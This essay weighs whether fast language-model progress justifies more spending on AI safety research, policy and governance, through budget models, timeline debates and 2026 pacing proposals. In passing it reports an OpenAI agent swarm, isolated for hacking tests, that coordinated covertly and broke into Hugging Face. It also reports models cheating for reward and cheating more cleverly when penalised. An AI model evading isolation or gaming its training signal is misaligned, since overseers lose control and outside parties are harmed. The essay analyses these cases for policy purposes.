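# Does rapid progress in language models justify more investment in AI safety research, policy and governance?

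## The argument and its premises

Large language models are AI systems that learn from vast quantities of text to predict and produce more of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now also run them as agents, which write and execute code, operate other software and carry out tasks with many steps. These models have improved quickly, and many people conclude that society should therefore spend more on making AI safe and on governing it. They usually argue that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system under control, so the world should put more effort into the problem while there is still time.

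In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a version of this argument, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They noted that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they saw a real risk that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development deliberately.

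Several steps lie between that observation and that request. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The capabilities of AI systems will advance quickly.
2. More capable systems bring greater risks unless people do safety and governance work.
3. At present levels of investment, people will not do that work in time.
4. Extra investment would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

Conclusion: investment in AI safety research, policy and governance should rise.

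Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) defended all four premises in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They pointed out that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, and they took seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within the current decade or the next. They explained that the reward signal in training usually fails to capture everything developers want, so a system may meet its literal specification without doing what they intended, or pursue a goal nobody chose. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and judged that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They wanted large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

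The support for these premises is uneven. The small share of publications on safety shows that it is a minority interest among AI researchers, but the field could still be large enough for its task. On whether more money would help, Bengio and colleagues reasoned that few people had worked on many of the open problems, so more research might make progress. They also admitted that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time. Their argument is a fair reason to try, but it gives little support for a figure as large as a third.

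### Why fast progress is not enough

Premise 1 alone implies nothing about safety budgets. Digital cameras improved rapidly for years without anyone concluding that governments should fund camera safety. People can also accept premise 1 and ask for money for something else. In November 2026, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists sent the leaders of the European Union an open letter titled "An Urgent Call: Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution". According to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026), they wanted a dedicated AI allocation in the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget because Europe was falling further behind the United States and China. Their five demands concerned red tape, capital for growing companies, public investment, research institutes and a competitiveness agenda with yearly targets, but not safety.

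The speed of progress affects the case for safety funding mainly through premise 3. Safety and governance work has a lead time between funding and effect, and faster progress leaves less room for it. As an example, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that the ability of language models to help hackers has grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use.

Rapid progress can also weaken the argument. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems could accelerate safety research as well. Its co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. If AI accelerated safety research enough, premise 3 would fail even though premise 1 was true. Rapid progress also counts against premise 4, at least for slow research programmes, because one that needs six years is worth little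 if the danger arrives in two.

Premise 4 also involves a trade-off, which Gan (2026) analyzes for computing power in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A company can use its chips to train stronger models, make models safer or serve customers, so moving chips to safety takes them from the other uses. In Gan's reference scenario, capability research gets 50 percent of the chips, safety 5 percent and customers 45 percent, over an 18-month burst of progress with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose a regulator accepts a loss to customers equivalent to about two months of service over that period, and moves the freed computing power to safety, mostly in the early months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk were lower.

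On those figures, extra safety work would be well worth the money. But Gan takes the starting risk from other people's judgements and assumes that safety research builds knowledge that reduces every later danger. The calculation therefore quantifies premise 4 for someone who already believes that safety research works, but gives a doubter no reason to believe it.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "more investment" can mean more than is spent today or more than would be right if progress were slow. Suppose a government spends 100 million a year. If it should spend 200 million however fast AI progresses, it should double its budget, but rapid progress is not the reason. If it should spend 60 million under slow progress and 100 million under fast progress, then fast progress justifies the extra 40 million, but the government already spends it.

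Public appeals nearly always ask for more spending than today. Evidence of fast progress justifies an increase only if someone also shows that present budgets have not caught up. The case for an increase can also rest on growing wealth instead of the speed of AI. Gan points to economic growth models by Jones and by Aschenbrenner in which society shifts resources towards safety as it grows richer, provided that the value of extra consumption declines fast enough.

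### Four meanings of "rapid"

People who agree that progress is rapid may have quite different facts in mind.

"Rapid progress" may mean the yearly rate of improvement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's older estimate was that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that it doubled about every 3.5 months for more recent models, or grew roughly tenfold a year. A regulator can use such a rate to guess how soon a rule will be out of date, but not how far AI is from becoming dangerous.

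The case for more spending can also start from what models can already do and the incidents they have already caused. That case would survive a slowdown, because current capabilities and their risks would remain even if all progress stopped. Chan and colleagues observe that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. In July 2026, a swarm of agents that OpenAI had assigned to hacking tests in isolation from one another coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

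Others mean that a threshold is near. A person's timelines are a probability distribution over when transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation, will arrive. "Short" timelines put most of the probability within a few years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own timelines for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Someone with a distribution that wide can warn about the next few years and still think a later date more likely, which explains some of the disagreement between people who each name a single year.

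"Rapid" can also refer to how suddenly AI crosses the threshold. Chan and colleagues contrast the "rapid but largely steady" progress of recent years with an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does AI research compresses years of advances into months or less. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord separates two versions of this explosion. In the older, which he attributes to the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single program keeps rewriting its own code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can step in. In the present-day version, thousands of researchers and AI systems work together, and AI takes on more of the research over time.

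The speed of AI progress matters to budgets because governments can respond to a gradual rise in capabilities as it happens. Chan and colleagues argue that in an intelligence explosion, progress would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to rely on what they had prepared beforehand. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the point to problems beyond the control of AI itself, including new bioweapons and a seizure of power by whoever controls the most capable systems.

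### Research, policy and governance

Investment here covers money, skilled staff, computing power and political effort. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions. Investment also includes much smaller contributions, such as the fellowships and shared infrastructure for outside researchers in the Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects*.

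AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they do not. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a key method for training language models on human feedback, described one open problem in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Training produces models that pursue high scores, and some of them cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Finding a way to correct the cheating without this side effect would be safety research.

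Policy work means designing rules and trying to get governments or companies to adopt them. After the US elections of November 2026, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and mandatory reporting of incidents to Congress might win large majorities in both parties. Somebody has to draft such bills and find 60 votes for them in the Senate, or 67 if the president vetoes them.

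AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. Examples include the British and American AI safety institutes, which *Affirmative safety* (2024) lists among the bodies developing standards and tests, and which need staff every year. A case in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) illustrates the difference between governance and policy work. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with the company's permission, measuring how much AI was speeding up its own development. Campaigning for a law that required companies to allow such visits would be policy work, while an inspectorate that carried them out would be governance.

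### How the debate shifted

In her newsletter *Rising Tide*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, described how the argument from speed changed. Before ChatGPT, she recalled, "short timelines" meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. This was a bold claim, and one 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend a probability above 10 percent by 2036. Since preparation could take years or decades, people with short timelines wanted to start at once on safety research, on international consensus about which systems are too dangerous to build, and on security at the companies. Their opponents saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced in the next 30 years and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions.

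Both sides' forecasts have since shifted. According to Ord's account of Toner's essay, many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Ord's own example of someone with a long timeline is Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within half a decade.

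People who urge calm now cite the same estimate, "10 to 20 years", that was once the reason to start early. Anyone who thought in 2016 that it was reason enough to begin cannot treat it as a reason to relax today, unless something else in the argument has changed. Premise 3 could have become false since then if enough money and talent have arrived.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Toner's essay objected that timelines had shortened only among people Toner knows in tech circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when somebody asked whether AI could soon replace them. The anecdote is weak evidence on AI, but the complaint about whose opinions get counted is reasonable.

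The shortest AI timelines became shorter again during 2026. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. By November he was telling audiences that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Mother Jones, the most influential new evidence was METR's report from its weeks at Anthropic, which estimated that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important data. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

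### Four positions on spending

The people who argue about these budgets fall into four broad camps:

- Fast progress makes more investment urgent, because the danger may be no more than a few years away and, as Christiano argues, people need to act on it immediately.
- The size of the existential risk, meaning the chance of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, justifies investment at any speed, a view close to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, whose authors disclaim any knowledge of the date and want humanity to react soon all the same.
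- The money should go to harms that AI already causes and to resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source, since talk of doomsday, as sceptics argue in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), distracts attention from the technology's more immediate effects.
- Much of the new spending should wait, because AI may change the world more slowly than its test scores suggest, and money that goes out before anyone knows what the dangerous systems will look like may pay for the wrong research and the wrong rules.

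## The case that fast progress makes more investment urgent

People who want more spending because AI is advancing quickly usually argue that society has to finish a certain amount of safety research and rule-making before transformative AI arrives. The sooner it arrives, the more of that work society has to do each year.

### What a deadline does to a budget

A small model makes the reasoning precise. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

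finished safety work = T × s^λ

Here T is the number of years left, s is yearly spending, and λ is a number below 1, which means that each additional unit of yearly spending buys less than the one before. Returns diminish because skilled researchers are scarce and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Suppose that spending s units a year produces s^λ units of work a year, and that λ is 0.5. If society has 10 years left and spends 1 unit a year, it finishes 10 units of work and spends 10 units in total. If AI will arrive in 5 years instead, society has to do 2 units of work a year to finish the same amount, so yearly spending has to quadruple to 4 and total spending doubles to 20.

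The size of the effect depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Yearly spending when T halves | Total bill when T halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no diminishing returns) | 2 times as much | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 5 times |

Someone who doubts that money can speed up research much should be especially keen to start early, and should expect a crash programme near the end to achieve very little for the money.

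The formula also makes late spending look more effective than it is, because it leaves out the delay between spending money and getting results. If that delay is two years, only eight years out of ten are productive, and only three out of five. Cutting the time available from ten years to five then means yearly spending has to rise about sevenfold. With two years left, no budget would be large enough to finish the work.

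A more basic weakness is the assumption that society needs a fixed amount of work. Perhaps every piece of work removes a little risk, and the work is never finished. A funder who weighs the risk removed against the money spent would then respond differently to a shorter deadline. If each doubling of finished work removed the same amount of risk, the best response to losing half the time would be to double yearly spending, so total spending would stay the same. If each unit of work removed the same amount of risk regardless of how much had already been done, the best yearly budget would not change.

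The deadline argument is strongest for work that must be ready by a certain point and is useless until finished, such as developing a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving the people who oversee it. It is weaker for work that helps a little at every stage.

### Short timelines first

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, but many people who reason from deadlines think this uncertainty matters less than it seems. They argue that if transformative AI is far away, work needed only for a distant date can wait with little harm. If it is near, work that people don't do now will never get done. They conclude that funders should support work for short timelines now and the rest later. This argument does not require short timelines to be likely.

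Supporters also argue that fast progress leaves safety work more neglected. If AI arrives in three years, few people will have worked on its safety beyond those who already do or who join very soon, so each of them makes a larger difference than if it took twenty years and many others had time to join.

People also know more about near-term AI systems. Those that arrive in the next few years will probably resemble today's language models, which researchers can already experiment on. AI that arrives in the 2040s might use methods that nobody has invented yet, in a world with a different balance of power between countries.

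Early arrival of AI may account for most of the danger, because it would leave so little time to prepare. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI arrives within five years, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, and an 80 percent chance that it arrives later, with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Early arrival then contributes 5 percentage points of risk and later arrival 4, so more than half the risk comes from a scenario with a one-in-five chance of happening. This argument works only for people who are fairly optimistic about later arrival. Someone who expects catastrophe almost regardless of when AI arrives might prefer to work on longer timelines, where success looks at least possible.

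Finally, starting early makes it easier to change plans. A team that tests current models can turn to slower projects if progress stalls, but it could not recover years lost to waiting for a distant date.

This argument fails for work whose steps must be done one after another over many years. If an international agreement takes eight years to negotiate and put into force, and AI is ten years away, a government that devotes the first five years to emergency measures will start negotiating three years too late. Building a research field has the same problem, because students need years of training before they can supervise others. The argument therefore justifies funding urgent projects first, but not spending everything on them. It also assumes that a given effort does at least as much good if AI arrives early as if it arrives late. People who have tried to estimate this effect, which they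 call leverage, have challenged that assumption.

### A third of the budget

Bengio and colleagues asked that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to specific unsolved problems, including overseeing models that can produce false but convincing output, understanding how models reach their decisions, and testing for dangerous capabilities before a model is in use. They suggested that governments could supplement research grants with prizes and with advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not exist yet.

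When progress is fast, an advantage of asking companies to spend a share of their AI research budget on safety, rather than a fixed sum, is that safety spending grows with the budget without anyone having to forecast that growth. Suppose a company spends 3 billion a year on AI research, including 1 billion on safety, and then triples its research budget. If it kept safety at a third of the budget, it would spend 3 billion on safety, whereas a fixed 1 billion would fall to a ninth of the budget. But safety researchers might not be able to use three times the money in a single year.

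Bengio and colleagues recommended that governments adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress is slow. People who disagree about timelines could support the same law. But regulators would need to know when a model had reached a milestone, and Bengio and colleagues conceded that existing tests could sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but could not rule one out. They therefore wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, through structured arguments called safety cases. They also wanted regulators to have far more money and staff than almost any government was planning.

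Companies adopted some of these proposals. Bengio and colleagues had asked them for "if-then" commitments, which name the safety measures a company will take if its models show specific dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly ties extra safeguards to capability thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

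American law moved slowly too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that individual states have led AI regulation so far. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and a power to block dangerous models, all of which Bengio and colleagues had wanted three years earlier.

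### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

One argument for caution when progress is fast doesn't depend on a deadline. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy in which every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. Nobody knows at the start, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society learns by waiting. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

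Acemoglu and Lensman found that when a technology's potential damage is large, the best policy is usually for society to adopt it later if it improves faster.

A sector that switches to the technology this year instead of next gains a year of extra output, which depends on how good the technology is now. It also risks a permanent harm that grows as fast as the technology does. Suppose people discount the future at 5 percent a year. A permanent harm that starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 2 percent a year is then equivalent to losing about 33 units today. If it grows by 4 percent a year, it is equivalent to losing 100. Doubling the growth rate triples the possible loss, while the gain from switching this year stays the same.

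Fast growth also means that a short delay in adoption hardly reduces the benefits, because most of them lie far in the future. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls almost to zero.

Faster improvement is also a reason to adopt a technology, because it pulls ahead of the old one sooner. Over short periods, this effect can outweigh the case for caution. Acemoglu and Lensman show that it cannot do so indefinitely, and that this period is shorter when growth is faster.

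The result depends on several assumptions about damage and learning:

- The damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities.
- After a disaster, the damage in each affected sector is at least as large as what the new technology produces there.
- Some adoption is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even if they turned out to harm learning.
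- Society learns about the danger as time passes, at a rate that does not depend on how widely it uses the technology.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans disputes the assumption about learning. He argues that if regulators discover harms by watching AI in real use, faster adoption is generally better because problems surface sooner and people can respond to them.

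Each assumption fits some harms. A school system cannot learn how chatbots affect its pupils unless some of them use one. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so people learned about that danger without a wide release. Gans's objection does not refute the case for gradual adoption where small trials reveal most of what wide use would.

Acemoglu and Lensman's result supports spending on governance more directly than spending on research. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast, and a government can correct this with taxes that differ by sector. If it cannot tax sectors separately, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Either policy needs officials who can tell which sectors are dangerous. The basic model does not include safety research, but research that revealed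 the danger sooner would have some value in it.

The model also covers only the use of the technology. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whatever society decides, but in 2026 people inside the AI companies proposed changing the actual rate of progress.

### Buying time as well as research

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the tools for a slowdown ready in case one ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

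In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough by itself, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

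His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

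In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He later argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He did not estimate by how much, so this part of the case rests on his judgement.

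Time and research money can partly substitute for each other. In the formula for finished work, with λ at 0.5, doubling the time left achieves as much as quadrupling yearly spending. A society that spends 4 units a year finishes 10 units of work in 5 years. With a sixth year, it could finish the same work on 2.8 units a year.

Slowing AI development and funding safety research are only partial substitutes, because each is worth little without the other. An extra year adds nothing if nobody does safety research in it, and it becomes more useful as more research is under way. Some preparations also take time however much money is available. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities. Banks and hospitals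 need time to replace vulnerable software even when somebody else has paid for the research. Unlike a research grant, however, a slowdown delays the benefits of AI, including the medical ones that Amodei himself emphasises.

Slowing down also requires investment. Somebody has to employ the evaluators, agree on how to measure progress and detect companies that cheat. Anyone who wants a slowdown on these terms therefore also has to support more spending on governance.

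### How much time can anyone buy?

The disadvantages of a slowdown depend on who takes part. Axios described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each participant does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that slows down alone therefore delays the most advanced AI only until a rival catches up. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could gain perhaps 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. The year or two that Amodei hopes for would require either Chinese cooperation or a larger American lead.

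The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that, besides talks with China, he supports restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also supports measures against the theft of models and against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of someone else's. If Chinese companies depend heavily on such copying, their progress would slow along with America's, which would gain more time. But the export controls may make China less willing to cooperate.

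Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei, but Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about accidents inside the companies, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

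### New commitments in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarised this limit as a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

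Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its own next model from November to January, and it will test a 14-day version of the waiting period. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Reassigning staff strengthens safety research and also gives it more time, since fewer people are left to make models more capable.

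Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". In the illustrative formula, a six-week delay across the whole industry would be worth about as much as a 5 percent rise in yearly safety spending if the danger were five years away, or about a 24 percent rise if it were one year away. A delay at one company would be worth less, because its rivals keep working.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing when it called for common standards on the same day as Amodei's essay. It proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which would rise as safeguards improve (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Developers would first have to show that they can reliably monitor how a model behaves. Such limits would make further progress depend on safety research,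 so companies that want stronger models would have a commercial reason to fund it.

Critics doubted that any of this amounts to much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that outside evaluators had not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also thought a company could easily game the proposed risk reports. The Bulgarian news site Actualno pointed out in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) that both companies had kept releasing their most advanced models while pledging more for safety, and that Anthropic had released two in November alone.

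Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

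## The case that the size of the risk justifies investment at any speed

Suppose two people agree that AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but one expects the danger around 2030 and the other around 2050. Supporters of this position think both should want a large safety budget now. In their view, the right budget depends on the probability of a catastrophe, the value of what humanity would lose, and how much of the risk the money can remove.

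The speed of progress matters only if it changes how much spending on AI safety is worth. Fast progress may make a catastrophe more likely and leave less time for the money to take effect. It also brings the loss closer, which makes preventing it worth more because governments give less weight to later benefits. But if progress slowed and a substantial risk remained, there would still be a case for spending.

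### Preparing for a distant arrival

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered colleagues who thought superintelligent AI was too far off to worry about. One of them, Andrew Ng, had compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not know in advance how much time they needed.

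TIME retells another of his comparisons, in which a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply.

Russell's argument works well against people who would wait simply because the date is distant, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. In his example, astronomers know that the asteroid is coming and what a collision would do. If the chance of a collision were one in a thousand, a few good telescopes might be a better purchase than an emergency project. Speed also still matters under his argument, because a job that certainly takes five years can wait if the deadline is fifty years away. Even if work should start now, setting a budget requires numerical estimates of the risk.

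### Putting a price on the risk

Governments already put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death from road accidents and pollution. To estimate that value, economists ask people what they would pay for a slightly smaller risk of dying, often a reduction of about 1 in 10,000. Or they look at what people pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms, and at how much more workers earn for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

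In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied the method to AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimated, spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year to avoid it could be appropriate, depending on how well the spending works. The calculation counts only the deaths of people alive today and gives no weight to future generations.

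Jones took the idea from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

A weakness of the method is that it applies evidence about very small risks to a much larger one. Somebody who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk. Jones's full model partly allows for this, because in it giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it left.

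### Consumption against safety

In the model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. A single danger waits at the end of a period of, say, ten years. If humanity survives it, people enjoy the rest of their lives. Society should shift money from consumption to safety until the last dollar does equal good in both uses. Jones writes this condition as:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

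Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left-hand side is safety spending relative to consumption. On the right, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, which economists call an elasticity. δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The speed of AI progress is not in the formula, so it can matter only by changing one of the quantities on the right.

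Jones first filled in numbers that he considered low. He set the elasticity at 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by a hundredth of a percent of its size. He took a risk of 1 percent over two decades. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. The result is:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this share of GDP "likely optimal", but by March he had changed this to "could be optimal". The caution is sensible because the 0.01 is a guess and the answer is proportional to it.

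The rough sum also can't produce a budget of zero, because it assumes that a 1 percent increase in spending always achieves the same percentage reduction in risk, however little society spends to begin with. The full model drops that assumption. In its baseline version, the risk is 1 percent if nobody does anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on:

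remaining risk = 1% × (½ + ½ × ½ⁿ)

where n is total spending, measured in years of GDP.

Assuming a life is worth $10 million and the danger arrives in ten years, Jones found that the best budget was 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

### Does the date matter?

Jones also calculated the best budget for a danger 5 or 20 years away. Multiplying the yearly share by the number of years gives the total:

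| Years until the danger | Best yearly share of GDP | Total, in years of GDP | Removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0.85 | 44% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.6 | 67% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.0 | 76% |

In Jones's model, halving the time from ten years to five barely changes the yearly budget, so society spends about half as much in total and ends up less safe. The deadline model in the previous section gave a much larger increase in yearly spending because it required a fixed amount of work, whereas in Jones's model every dollar removes a little risk.

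If the danger is 20 years away, the yearly share falls by more, but partly for a reason unrelated to the speed of research. Jones values the life of a typical 40-year-old with 40 years left, and only 20 of those years would be at stake.

Other assumptions affect the answer more. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the best yearly share of GDP falls from 15.8 to 8.3 percent. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share falls to 5.9 percent. If people care about one future generation as large as the present one, it rises to 29.5 percent. On these figures, whether the danger is five or ten years away changes the best share by roughly 1 percent of GDP, while halving the initial risk changes it by more than 7 percent.

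Fixing a problem in this calculation weakens its apparently strong support for the view that the size of the risk matters and the speed of progress hardly does.

### A mismatch of units

Jones's budgets are too large for his own assumptions. In his introductory calculation, avoiding a 1 percent risk entirely is worth at most 5 to 10 percent of income a year. But his full model gives a figure of 15.8 percent a year to avoid a third of that risk.

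The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. In the model, one unit of income is ten years' income, so society's budget is 15.8 percent of a decade's income. But the model values a life at 180 units before discounting, and 180 is a life's worth in single years of consumption. In ten-year units the value should be 18, so the model gives the benefits of safety ten times too much weight relative to the costs.

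A calculation in dollars confirms this. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that under the baseline assumptions, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 to the average American but costs about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk the most, each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

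Recalculating the model with matching units, and changing nothing else, gives quite different budgets from those Jones reports:

- At the baseline risk of 1 percent, the best budget is zero.
- Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent.
- A 5 percent risk justifies about 8 percent of GDP a year.
- A 10 percent risk justifies 15.8 percent a year, which was Jones's answer for a 1 percent risk.

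The case for enormous budgets therefore holds only for people who think the risk is well above 1 percent. Many do, and Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

Speed also matters more after the correction. For a 10 percent risk, the best yearly spending is about 28 percent of GDP with five years left, 16 percent with ten and 6 percent with twenty, while the total stays between 1.2 and 1.6 years of GDP. In this version of the model, the case for investment "at any speed" is right about the total, which depends largely on the size of the risk, but next year's budget still depends on the speed of progress.

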